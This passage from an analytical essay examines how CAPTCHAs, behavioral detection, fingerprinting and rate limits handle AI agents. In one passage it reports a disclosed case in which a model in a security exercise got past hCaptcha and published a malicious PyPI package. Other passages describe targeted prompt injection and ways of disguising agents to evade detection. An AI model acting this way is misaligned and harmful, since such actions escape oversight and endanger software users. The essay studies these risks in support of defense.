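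Forty cents is still more than a hundred times what solving services charge per puzzle, though that price is for a different kind of puzzle. At 31 seconds each, a thousand of the new puzzles would take a worker more than eight hours, so a service would probably charge more than $3 for them. Puzzles that agents can't solve may therefore keep an attacker's costs from falling below roughly the price of low-paid human labor.

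Such puzzles also take up honest visitors' time, about 8,600 hours for every million people shown one. Many sites therefore show puzzles only to visitors whose background signals look suspicious.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells both puzzles and background detection, made the case for puzzles in February. The company reports that attack volume regularly falls by 70% to 90% after a site installs its enterprise product, even if the site already had another defense. It also points to attackers who route their traffic through millions of home internet connections, each making only a few requests a day. A defense that looks for unusual activity from one address will miss these attackers, but a puzzle imposes a cost on every request they make.

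The point about home connections is sound. The 70% to 90% figure is weaker evidence for puzzles, because it measures the whole product, including the background detection. It also comes from hCaptcha's own customers, with no comparison group, and the count might miss attacks that the product mistook for human traffic. A fall in volume at one site may also mean that the attackers moved to another. Still, if the cost claim is right, attackers should leave a site that has become less profitable, and the figure is consistent with that.

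hCaptcha also argues that its puzzles are a moving target, since it replaces or changes any that programs start to solve. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a study that tested a similar strategy against a solver that learns from use. The solver passed 85.4% of puzzles overall. In a simulated year, the defender altered its images every month to defeat the solver's fastest component, and the solver recovered each time. The simulation didn't include switching to an entirely new kind of task, which hCaptcha can also do, so it doesn't settle the argument. But it does suggest that a change which stops a solver today may buy only a short time.

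### Slowing an attacker down

Current agents can be very slow at puzzles. Liu, Luo and colleagues found that models set to reason at length spent 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. Many puzzles expire, so a slow solver can fail even with the right answer. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 passed only 28% of the time, partly because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

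In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case involving Claude Mythos 5, and in September it released the model's transcript. The model was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access but did. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, but needed an account, and hCaptcha's puzzles delayed it for a long time. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of the model going over the same pictures repeatedly until the challenge expired. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), these attempts filled hundreds of pages of the model's 1,022-page log.

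The model eventually got past the CAPTCHA, although Capelouto (2026) reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the test had stumped it. Anthropic confirms that the model registered an account and published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. The CAPTCHA delayed a single persistent agent that had hours to work on it, and nobody used the delay to stop the agent.

Delay helps most when time is short, as in a sale of concert tickets, or when someone is watching and can respond. It does little to limit the total number of passes, because an attacker can run many agents at once. If a thousand agents each took 77 minutes per attempt and succeeded 5.9% of the time, they would still pass about 46 puzzles an hour. But at $6 per attempt, those 46 passes would cost more than $4,600, so in this example the price would deter the attacker long before the delay did.

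### When the agent has permission

A failed puzzle is a false positive when a person has sent the agent to buy something, although all of the above treats it as a success for the defense. Luo and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs are common on shopping sites and login pages, where people most want an agent's help. Zhang, Fan and colleagues add that one failed puzzle can stop an entire task. If an agent passes 69% of puzzles and a task includes two, it will finish less than half the time with one attempt at each.

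Benchmarks for web agents tend to leave out sites with CAPTCHAs or run their own CAPTCHA-free copies of websites, so scores can overstate how many tasks an agent would complete on the open web.

Puzzles also reward the wrong agents, because a site admits an agent that solves a test meant for people and poses as a person, but turns away an agent that declines to solve it. hCaptcha complains that some companies disguise their agents with the same techniques that criminals use, and thinks that legitimate agents should identify themselves. But an agent gains nothing by identifying itself if the site responds with a puzzle or a block. hCaptcha lets its customers choose whether to block, challenge or restrict agents. Challenging them makes little sense for a shop that wants their business, because solving a puzzle doesn't show that a customer sent the agent.

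An agent can pause and ask its user to solve the puzzle. This works if the user is at the screen, and it gives the site real evidence that a person is involved. But it removes much of the reason for sending an agent, especially on a task that runs overnight. Some people would also struggle with the puzzle. Liu, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be a particular burden for people with disabilities. In CaptchaArena, even the two people who provided the human scores failed about a third of the puzzles of one picture-selection type.

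No level of CAPTCHA difficulty separates authorized agents from attackers' agents, because both may run on the same model. Making the puzzles harder for agents would turn away more of both, and making them easier would admit both.

CAPTCHAs are unsuited to calls between programs. An agent that requests data through the Model Context Protocol, or hands a task to another agent through A2A, usually has no page on which to display a puzzle and no person to look at it. Requiring a solved puzzle would block harmless agents that couldn't solve it, and it wouldn't reveal the intentions of the agents that got through.

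## Human movement and a familiar browser: behavioral detection

A non-interactive defense scores a visitor from background signals instead of showing a puzzle. Site owners like them because puzzles drive customers away and because a whole visit provides more evidence than a single checkpoint. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four well-known bot defenses on 350,174 landing pages and found at least one on 35,786 sites. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle, made up 67% of what they found. The true totals are probably higher, since many sites protect only their login and payment pages.

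### From signals to a score

The evidence comes from several places:

- Code in the page records where the pointer goes, how long each click lasts, the gaps between keystrokes, and scrolling.
- The browser reports its version, screen size, fonts and number of processor cores, and the code can check whether these fit together.
- The network address shows whether a request comes from a home connection or a data center. The first message of an encrypted connection also lists the encryption methods that the visitor's software supports, and that list differs between programs.
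- Cookies and a signed-in account show whether the browser has a history of ordinary use.

The defense turns these signals into numbers and combines them into a score. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more trust, and the default cutoff is 0.5. The site's owner decides what happens below the cutoff, such as refusing the request or asking for further proof of identity.

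A single score doesn't show which signal produced it. A score of 0.3 could reflect an odd pointer path or a new browser with no cookies. Google doesn't reveal how it computes the score, so researchers have to change one thing at a time and see how the score changes.

### A third label for agents

Choudhary's study, from the Technical University of Munich, measured how often detectors that can label a session only "human" or "bot" mistake an agent for a person. The researchers trained four such detectors on 5,000 sessions. The human sessions came from a public collection of pointer movements from people solving CAPTCHAs, and the bot sessions were generated from statistical descriptions of bot behavior. The researchers then tested the detectors on 1,025 real sessions in which Claude used Chrome for tasks such as filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

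A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. The figure was 34.5% for SAINT, a more elaborate network, and 30.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The fourth detector, XGBoost, classified none of the agent sessions as human.

On average, the two networks gave the agent sessions a 63% probability of being bots, not far above the 50% cutoff. According to the study, this shows that the networks were unsure about unfamiliar input, not that agents move like people.

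The researchers then added the label "agent" and trained detectors on agent sessions as well. Three types of detector, each trained ten times, labeled every agent session correctly, with about 154 agent sessions in each test. They still mislabeled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions as bots.

XGBoost caught every agent with only two labels, so Choudhary overstates the case in blaming the original error on the missing third label. Choudhary calls this result a coincidence because XGBoost relied on missing scroll and pointer data, but the detectors with three labels relied on much the same missing data. Choudhary also concedes that a detector with two labels would catch agents if its training data included agents marked as bots.

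The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from training on agents. The extra label lets a site tell agents from bots, so it can admit one and block the other.

### The control program gave the agents away

The researchers had expected to recognize agents by their rhythm, with a pause while the model reasons and then a burst of actions. They designed four measurements to capture this pattern, but removing all four did not lose any detections.

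Playwright, a widely used program, carried out Claude's actions in the browser, and its mouse input made the agents detectable. People using a mouse produce a steady stream of small movements and hold the button down for a slightly different time at each click. Playwright produced few pointer movements, and its clicks all lasted about the same time. Using only the rate of pointer movements and the variation in click length, the detectors found every agent without mistaking anyone else for one. They also recognized agents whose pointer paths the researchers had replaced with recorded human ones, because Playwright still delivered the clicks.

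So the detectors recognized a control program, not a language model. An ordinary script that uses Playwright would presumably leave the same traces, and the synthetic bots in the study may have made bots and agents look easier to separate than they are. The data cover one model and one control program, and the researchers acknowledge that agents that control a browser in another way might not leave these traces.

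The human data are also a weak match for the agent data, because people solving CAPTCHAs don't scroll or type. To check whether the detectors were just recognizing the task, the researchers repeated the test using only measurements that both kinds of session could produce. The detectors still found every agent. This partly answers the objection, but a test with people doing the same tasks as the agents would be better.

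A high detection rate can be misleading. In the study, a detector that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught 100% of agents by labeling every session "agent", so two-thirds of its labels were wrong.

### Vendors' tests without human visitors

That warning applies to two tests by companies that sell detectors. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares its own product, Proof of Human, with four competitors. The test ran each product against 150 automated sessions, ten for each combination of task and type of automation. The five tasks included a sign-up form and a survey, and the three types of automation were fixed scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents.

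Proof of Human identified more than 86% of the sessions. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, followed by FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile, and the lowest rate was 33%. Since only a third of the sessions came from AI agents, a product could score 33% by catching every fixed script and no agents. Roundtable acknowledges that it didn't measure how often any of the products flagged people. It also counted an hCaptcha puzzle as a detection unless the agent solved it. Many agents declined to try, so hCaptcha's score is an upper bound.

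Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports an even larger gap in a test by Resemble AI, another vendor. Six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of the agents, and Resemble's own product caught at least 98.8%. The company did not give the sample size or say how often people were mistaken for agents.

Depending on the missing error rate, most of the visitors that Resemble's product flags could be human. Suppose that the product wrongly flags 1% of people, and that one visitor in 300 is an agent, as in Packer's count. Among 300,000 visitors, the product would flag 988 of the 1,000 agents and 2,990 people, so about three out of four flagged visitors would be human.

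Roundtable attributes its ranking to the signals each product uses. It says the top three products analyze both behavior and device, while the other two rely mainly on the device and the network. The five products also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the signals explain the ranking, and *Broken Gates* found something different.

### When the browser and account decide

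Ousat and colleagues built their own protected websites and kept them online for more than eight months before the final tests. They first tried seven commercial solving services, running 100 trials of each service on each type of defense it supported.

The services passed the older reCAPTCHA v2 every time. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha's puzzles. Both solved the easy puzzles every time, but one solved only 58% of the hard ones. Against reCAPTCHA v3, the seven services passed 23% of the time on average. Three never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time.

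A solving service returns a token, a piece of data that shows the website a visitor has passed. A token for a puzzle is valid no matter who solved it. But a reCAPTCHA v3 token carries a score for the session that produced it, and Ousat and colleagues think the services' sessions have too little of the history that earns a good score. Turnstile is also a background check and usually shows no puzzle, yet all six services that supported it passed every time.

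The researchers then tested four agents, changing only the browser and account each one used, with 20 attempts per combination. Without an established account and browser history, every agent scored 0.1 on reCAPTCHA v3. With them, successful attempts scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few failures came from agents that didn't finish logging in.

Human-like movement made no difference to these results. The agents clicked and typed in different ways, and reCAPTCHA v3 accepted even the one that never moved the pointer. Turnstile rejected that agent every time because Turnstile also responded to how an agent's software produced input.

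This is nearly the reverse of Roundtable's explanation, in which reCAPTCHA v3 is behavioral and Turnstile checks the device. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reports Google's claim that reCAPTCHA v3 analyzes mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history. It may well do so, but on these sites the account and browser history mattered more than the other signals.

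### What a trusted account costs

An attacker can also spread the cost of an established account over many attempts, whereas a puzzle adds a new cost to each one. If an account costs *A* to obtain and supports *n* attempts before it loses its good standing, it adds *A*/*n* to the cost of each attempt. A hypothetical $20 account that lasts for 1,000 attempts adds two cents to each.

Ousat and colleagues ran two of the agents with four language models, making 100 login attempts with each combination. The share of logins completed ranged from 55% to 99% across combinations, but every completed login received a reCAPTCHA v3 score of at least 0.9. The researchers found that reCAPTCHA v3 placed no measurable burden on the agent once it had a trusted account.

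These were harmless logins on the researchers' own sites, so they don't show how large *n* would be for someone committing fraud. A site can keep *n* small by limiting what one account may do. The researchers also suggest tying trust to a particular device, so that an attacker can't simply move that trust to another machine.

The experiment had no human comparison either. A person with a new browser and no established account might also have scored 0.1. If so, the low scores partly reflect a lack of history, and the defense would block both agents and people who value their privacy.

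Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) got a different result with reCAPTCHA v3. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, they sent six agents to nine protected test sites early that year. Five of the six passed reCAPTCHA v3 in at least one setup, as did Playwright running a fixed script with no AI. Browser Use was among the agents that passed, even though it starts with a fresh browser session by default. Ousat and colleagues could get it past reCAPTCHA v3 only with an established account.

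The higher scores might be explained by differences in the sites' age and traffic, or by the university network with a good reputation that several of Fayolle and colleagues' agents used. Ousat and colleagues warn that reCAPTCHA v3's scoring can change over time and from site to site. An established account was decisive on their sites, but it isn't required everywhere.

### Recognizing a particular agent

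Fayolle and colleagues also tried to identify which program had made each visit. They trained a classifier on 1,370 visits by agents, ordinary automation programs and people, without using any mouse or typing data. Its accuracy depended on the evidence it received:

| Evidence | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| First message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
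| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

Agents that run in a company's data center were the easiest to identify because they tend to use identical machines. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported the same screen size, which no other visitor had. It also signs its requests, so sites can identify it directly. Agents on a user's own computer use that computer's network and often its browser, so only the browser properties distinguished them well.

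Modes that vendors advertise as "stealth" often made an agent easier to detect. Changing what a browser reports about itself can give it a combination of properties that no real browser has. An operator who turns on such a mode to help a harmless agent get through may instead make it more likely to be blocked.

The 99.3% figure is weak evidence of how a detector would perform with the public, because all the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers. A real site sees a huge variety of machines, some of them very odd. Being able to recognize an agent also doesn't mean a site will stop it. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense on the test sites in at least one setup, even though the classifier could identify them.

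In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues also recorded behavior. According to Fayolle and colleagues, those results suggest that behavior is a stronger signal than browser properties alone.

### Recognizing the model behind an agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used an agent's behavior to identify the language model behind it. They gave 14 models the same control program and had each carry out four sets of tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, along with its timing.

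Given complete sessions, their classifier reached an average F1 of 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Results for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96. The classifier needed a fairly long session to do this well, averaging 0.27 after 10 actions, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. This is consistent with the Munich study, where detectors didn't need rhythm because they could separate agents from people by the traces of the control program. When all the agents use one control program, detectors can't use those traces to tell them apart, so the model's rhythm becomes important.

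The fingerprint depends on both the model and the control program. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a classifier on agents with a different control program, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both programs brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also worked less well when agents paused at random, until the researchers retrained it on sessions with such pauses.

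The classifier has more trouble with models missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could tell that the missing model's sessions came from an unknown source. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks to 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite on another. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it. A site would have to keep collecting sessions from new models as companies release them.

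A site could use this method to find agents that misstate which model they run on, and a malicious site could use it to target attacks. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe a page that shows a prompt injection only to a model known to fall for it, so an inspector using a different model would see a harmless page. They also describe pages that lead an expensive model into long, pointless reasoning that the user pays for. The researchers didn't carry out either attack, but a site needs only an ordinary script to record an agent's behavior, and the agent gets no sign that the site is identifying it.

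### Touchscreens and the pressure to look human

Phones record touch in more detail than a web page records a mouse. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, collected swipes and taps from people of different ages and from several agents, across 21 apps. The agents swiped in straight lines, and their taps were almost instantaneous. One agent typically waited five to ten seconds between actions, and another waited 50 to 80 seconds. Trained classifiers recognized the unmodified agents almost perfectly.

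The researchers then tried to make the agents' touches more human. Changing one aspect of the movement could defeat a simple rule that checked that aspect, but classifiers that combined many measurements usually still recognized the agents. One change even made agents easier to recognize, because it repeated the same motion.

Zhu and colleagues argue that harmless agents need such disguises. Many apps earn money from advertisements, which an agent skips by going straight to its goal, so an app's owner may want to block even harmless agents. They give the example of Doubao Mobile Assistant, a phone agent that carried out tasks across several apps. Its activity set off security measures in WeChat and other large apps, which restricted many accounts.

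A disguise might help the users of one such agent. But if most honest agents disguise themselves, site owners will find it harder to tell them from dishonest ones, and owners who would have admitted an agent that identified itself won't know which agents to admit.

### Whether agents will stay detectable

Several independent results suggest that agents remain detectable. Control programs leave traces, data-center machines look alike, models have their own rhythms, and partial disguises often backfire. Song and colleagues' puzzle tests also support this, since many correct answers came with movements that failed the checks.

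Most of these studies used agents as supplied or changed only part of what a defense can measure. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found that an agent built to avoid detection got past most of the defenses they tested, although it still differed measurably from people in some ways.

Detection therefore probably works best on agents whose operators aren't trying to hide them, many of which are harmless. A determined attacker can put much more effort into disguising an agent than a customer who installs a shopping assistant. A site that blocks every agent it recognizes could turn away the customer's agent and let in the attacker's.

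### What a correct label reveals about intent

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a sender is a human or an agent. How much this reveals about harm depends on how much harmless traffic also comes from agents. Let *r* be the share of abusive requests that come from agents, divided by the share of harmless requests that do. Learning that a sender is an agent multiplies the odds that its request is abusive by *r*.

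Suppose that 1% of a site's requests are abusive. If agents send half of the abusive requests but only one in 300 of the harmless ones, *r* is 150, and the label "agent" raises the probability of abuse from 1% to 60%, which would justify a closer look. If agents later send 60% of the abusive requests and half of the harmless ones, *r* is only 1.2, and the same label raises the probability from 1% to just 1.2%. The label would then be almost useless for identifying abuse, even though the detector would be as accurate as before.

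Some companies already want agents as users. According to Fortune (2026), about a quarter of developers design programming interfaces mainly for agents, and companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have launched command-line tools for agents. More than half of developers worry about agents gaining unauthorized access. Behavioral detection, like a CAPTCHA, can't resolve that worry because it doesn't show whether anyone authorized the agent. A request sent directly to a programming interface also has no pointer path or browser to examine.

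Detection can still help a website owner direct traffic. A shop could send recognized agents to a simpler page, or ask them for credentials before they pay. A mistake would then inconvenience a visitor rather than block them.

Some services are right to check whether the sender is a person. A public opinion survey, for example, can't use an agent's answers, even if the agent's operator is honest. The survey's owner would still need to know how many real people a detector would exclude, and neither Roundtable's test nor Resemble's provides that figure.

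## Human pace: rate limits and activity baselines

Engineers designed rate limits and activity baselines around human habits. A rate limit caps how many requests one sender may make to a programming interface in a given time. Many services also keep an activity baseline, a record of what is usual for each account, and treat a sharp departure from it as a possible sign of theft.

Agents already send much of the traffic on some interfaces. Besides the 70% share at Stripe, Osmonbekov reports that agents drove 30% of monthly calls at Alpaca, a brokerage that customers reach through software, in the first quarter of 2026. Their share was in the single digits a quarter earlier. These appear to be shares of all calls, though the article's wording is ambiguous.

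Services built for programs set their limits far above human pace. The lowest standard limit in Anthropic's *Rate limits* lets an organization send a model 1,000 requests a minute. A site built for people has little reason to set its limits anywhere near that high.

### The token bucket

Anthropic and many other companies use a method called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to make a request and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. It works as follows:

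1. The server keeps a bucket for each sender, which it identifies by network address, account or key. A full bucket holds *B* permits.
2. The bucket gains *r* permits a second until it is full.
3. Each request uses up one permit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request, usually with error code 429, "Too Many Requests".

A sender can therefore make at most *B* + *rT* requests in any period of *T* seconds. If the bucket holds 60 permits and gains one a second, a person who opens a page every two seconds will never empty it, but a crude program that requests 20 pages a second will empty it in about three seconds.

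The method assumes that one sender is roughly one person and that a person acts slowly. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the web's unstated guarantees, describing the visitor as "a single individual, operating at human speed". Neither assumption was ever exact. For example, everyone in an office may share one network address.

### An honest burst

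Suppose a user asks an agent to compare holiday rentals. The agent starts eight helpers, which fetch 15 pages each, and all 120 requests reach the site within ten seconds. If the bucket starts full, it can supply 60 permits at once and about ten more as it refills, so about 70 requests succeed and 50 fail, even though the user wanted no more pages than a person might read in an evening.

The size of the bucket matters as much as the refill rate. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. If the bucket held only one permit, it would let through about 11 of the 120 requests.

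A refusal does little harm if the helpers wait and try again, because the remaining 50 pages take less than a minute more. Some agents fail instead of retrying. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic key. Three failed after a lost connection or a server error, when each had used about 45,000 tokens. According to the paper, all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

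They then simulated a rate-limited interface. With ten or more agents and no coordination, 72% to 100% of the agents failed. A program that queued the agents' requests and retried those that failed cut the failure rate to between 0% and 18%. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the higher figures describe agents that don't retry on their own. Retrying made the largest difference. When the program only limited how many requests were in progress at once, 82% of the agents still failed in one test.

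A server can also tell senders its limits in advance. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common format in which a server reports a sender's allowance, the period it covers and how much remains. An honest agent could use these figures to slow down before it received an error, but an attacker could also use them to stay just below the limit.

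### A thousand slow senders

Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 identities and sends 30 requests a minute from each. Each identity's bucket gains 60 permits a minute, so none runs low. Together the identities send 30,000 requests a minute, and the server accepts them all.

A rate limit is effective only to the extent that the identities it counts are hard to obtain. If each identity can send at most 60 requests a minute, the attacker needs at least 500 identities to send 30,000 a minute. If the server counts network addresses and the attacker can rent them for a cent each, 500 cost $5. If it counts accounts that require a verified bank card and cost $20 each on the black market, 500 cost $10,000. These prices are invented, but hCaptcha's account of attackers with millions of home connections suggests that addresses are cheaper than verified accounts.

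A limit over a longer period helps. The draft by Polli and colleagues gives an example policy that allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. Under it, each of the attacker's identities would reach its daily limit after 33 minutes, and the total would fall from 43 million requests a day to one million. The user comparing holiday rentals would wait for 20 pages and hardly notice the daily limit. But the attacker could get back to 43 million with 43 times as many identities.

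Services can also trust new identities less. Anthropic may start a new organization on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and raises them as the organization builds a history. This makes 1,000 new accounts less useful to an attacker, although the attacker can still open accounts early and wait, or steal old ones.

### When an account's habits change

Account-level anomaly detection looks for stolen logins. A detector typically records when an account is active, the places and networks it connects from, and how much it does. The detector then scores each new session by how unlikely it would be for the account's owner. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service asks for further proof of identity or locks the account.

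Suppose an accountant works from nine to six on an office connection and opens an average of 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 15. One evening the accountant asks an agent to check a year of invoices. The agent uses the accountant's login at 2 a.m., from a data center in another country, and opens 400 records an hour, which is 24 standard deviations above the accountant's average.

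The hour, the place and the volume are all unusual because the accountant delegated the job. A detector that treats these signals as independent will multiply three small probabilities and greatly overestimate the chance that someone has stolen the login.

Even a detector that avoids this mistake becomes much less useful when people commonly delegate tasks to agents. As with bot detection, harmless agent sessions would soon far outnumber thefts among the sessions it flags.

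WeChat's restrictions on users of the Doubao phone agent show that agents already conflict with these defenses in practice. Some agents would still pass some checks. For example, the hours when Meta's Muse is active would look normal, but the network it connects from would not.

The detector could learn to accept the accountant's agent. But its baseline would then include activity by day or night, from an office or a data center, at anywhere from 40 to 400 records an hour, so a thief's activity would fit it too.

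Some baselines track only volume. Anthropic's ramp limits restrict how fast an organization's use of a model can grow by capping it at the organization's highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step. A sudden burst can therefore fail even when it is under the ordinary limit. An agent that starts many helpers at once produces such a burst, while an attacker who increases use by one step a minute stays within the cap.

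### Attacks at machine speed

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on November 24, describes a rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". Security testers built these programs to let agents probe a system for weaknesses, and attackers now use them too. The weaknesses they exploit are all old, but Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC sees several advantages over attackers without such tools: the programs work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale.

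Defenders can still detect many of these attacks by their pace. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the programs try in quick succession to exploit everything a target exposes to the internet, which leaves defenders plenty of evidence. The NCSC says this activity is easy to detect, but warns that this may change if future frameworks are built for stealth.

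An attack can also finish quickly without sending requests at a high rate. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which an agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. The bucket in the earlier examples would allow 5,460 requests from one identity in that time. An agent that chose its requests well might need far fewer.

Other evidence points to faster attacks more than new ones. The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) from Sophos, a security vendor, finds that AI is shortening attacks, but finds little evidence so far of entirely new types. According to the NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency.

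Persistence may be harder to defend against than speed. A slow attack used to need a patient person or rely on a script that couldn't adapt. An agent can change its approach after each failure and continue for weeks, and at one attempt every ten minutes, or 144 a day, it would be slower than most customers.

### Counting cost instead of requests

One alternative is to count the work that a request causes. The software company GitHub does this for an interface that lets a single request ask for a lot of linked data. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* gives the example of a query for 100 projects, up to 50 issues in each project and up to 60 labels on each issue. Answering it may take 1 + 100 + 5,000 = 5,101 internal requests. GitHub divides this total by 100, rounds the result and counts the query as 51 points toward the rate limit.

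An older GitHub page, *Resource limitations*, sets a limit of 5,000 points an hour, which is enough for 98 such queries. A limit of 5,000 requests an hour would allow 5,000 such queries, which would generate about 25 million internal requests.

Providers of language models limit tokens as well as requests. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of these limits, lists six measures at OpenAI, including requests and tokens per minute and per day. OpenAI refuses requests once any one limit is reached. Anthropic doesn't count most input read from a cache, so if 80% of an organization's input comes from the cache, a limit of two million input tokens a minute allows ten million in total. This suits agents, which reread the same history at every step.

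Limiting how much computation each identity can use protects the server's capacity, but a harmful request, such as one that guesses a password or transfers money, may take almost no computation. An attacker with 1,000 identities also gets 1,000 allowances, whatever unit the limit uses.

### One budget for an agent and its helpers

In the holiday example, all eight helpers drew on one bucket. If the site had counted requests by network address and the helpers had run on eight machines, each would have had its own bucket and all 120 requests would have succeeded. But then any agent could increase its allowance by starting more helpers. A shared budget prevents this because requests from an agent and its helpers count toward the same total.

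Operators have their own reasons to limit what their agents use. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for teams of coding agents, reports that a runaway agent spent about $15 on tokens before anyone noticed. It recommends a budget for each task, with a warning at 80%, slower service at 90% and a stop at 100%. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) defends against attacks that trick an agent into wasting resources. Its experiments limited each task to 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, within an overall token budget.

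An operator can also set the budget in money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost of a task with *T* model steps and *K* tool calls as

cost = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢₙ · *n*ᵢₙ,ᵢ + *p*ₒᵤₜ · *n*ₒᵤₜ,ᵢ) + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per input and output token, the *n* terms count the tokens in step *i*, and *c*ⱼ is the cost of tool call *j*. For example, suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10. Twenty steps that each read 10,000 tokens and write 500 cost 50 cents, and 30 tool calls at a tenth of a cent add three more.

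A budget has to be large enough for an unusually long task, or it will stop legitimate work that is nearly finished. One wasteful agent can also use up the shared budget that the others need. Agyemang and colleagues therefore give each agent its own limit within the total, and save its work before stopping it.

The larger weakness is that a website can't tell which agents belong to the same operator unless the operator discloses it. A shared budget therefore limits only operators that cooperate, because an attacker can make its agents look unrelated.

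### Limits per principal

A site could instead count requests per principal, the person or organization an agent acts for. Ten agents working for one customer would then share that customer's allowance, no matter how many machines or keys they used. Anthropic already sets its rate limits per organization.

How well a rate limit works depends on what it counts. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires at least a limit on each combination of key and network address. With that limit alone, a thief could get 1,000 times the allowance by using one stolen key from 1,000 addresses. The specification also describes limits for each application across all its keys, for each customer organization and for each tool, which would close this gap.

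Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should have the same access rights as the person it represents, and that sites should slow agents down instead of blocking them. They propose that each request name the agent, the person behind it and its purpose. However, equal access rights don't determine how many pages an agent may open per minute. An agent limited to human pace is hardly worth using, but without that limit it may put far more load on the site than the person would.

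To apply such a limit, a site also has to know the principal, meaning the person or company an agent acts for. An agent can name someone else, but requiring proof of the principal's identity would let sites track everything that a person's agents do. Anonymous credentials could enforce a limit for each person without revealing who that person is. Even if a site could count each principal's activity perfectly, it would still have to decide how much to allow, since a company with 10,000 employees and a person with one assistant each count as one principal.

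### Baselines for an agent's own role

If an agent has its own account, a detector can compare the agent's activity with its own past instead of with a person's habits. For example, an invoice agent might open about 200 invoices at 2 a.m. every night from the same data center, with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 230 invoices, so it would catch a hijacked agent that tried to copy 300. The hour and the data center would not trigger a false alarm, because both are normal for this agent.

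An activity baseline works when the sender's job hardly changes. A general-purpose assistant may add one entry to a calendar on Monday and read 300 pages about mortgages on Tuesday. If it opens an average of 60 pages a day with a standard deviation of 100, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average triggers at 360 pages, and the theft of 300 documents goes unnoticed. A threshold low enough to catch the theft would also interrupt the mortgage research. For an agent whose legitimate tasks vary this much, no amount of history gives a useful baseline. A new agent has no history at all, and a model update can change an agent's behavior overnight.

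*RATION* (2026) needs no history because it takes limits from the task. A language model assigns the user's request to a category and extracts any limits the user stated. If a user asks for up to three tickets at no more than $200 in total, the system can cap both the number of purchases and the total spent. The system instructs the model not to invent restrictions, so a request such as "plan my trip" yields no stated limits. The model may also misread the request. Setting limits this way requires seeing the user's request, which a website usually can't do.

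### Payment per request

Charging for each request doesn't require identities to be scarce, because splitting traffic among 1,000 accounts doesn't change the total bill. At a tenth of a cent per request, the user's 120 holiday pages would cost 12 cents, and the attacker's 30,000 requests a minute would cost $1,800 an hour.

A version of this already exists for crawlers. As Bandara and colleagues recount, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and introduced a system through which crawlers pay for access. Publishers had received little in return for free access. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was copying 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site.

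Bandara and colleagues nonetheless oppose a universal charge. They argue that an agent should pay only what its user would, and so nothing for a page the user could read for free. They prefer subscriptions measured in tokens, with a rate-limited free tier. Those rate limits would again work only if identities were scarce.

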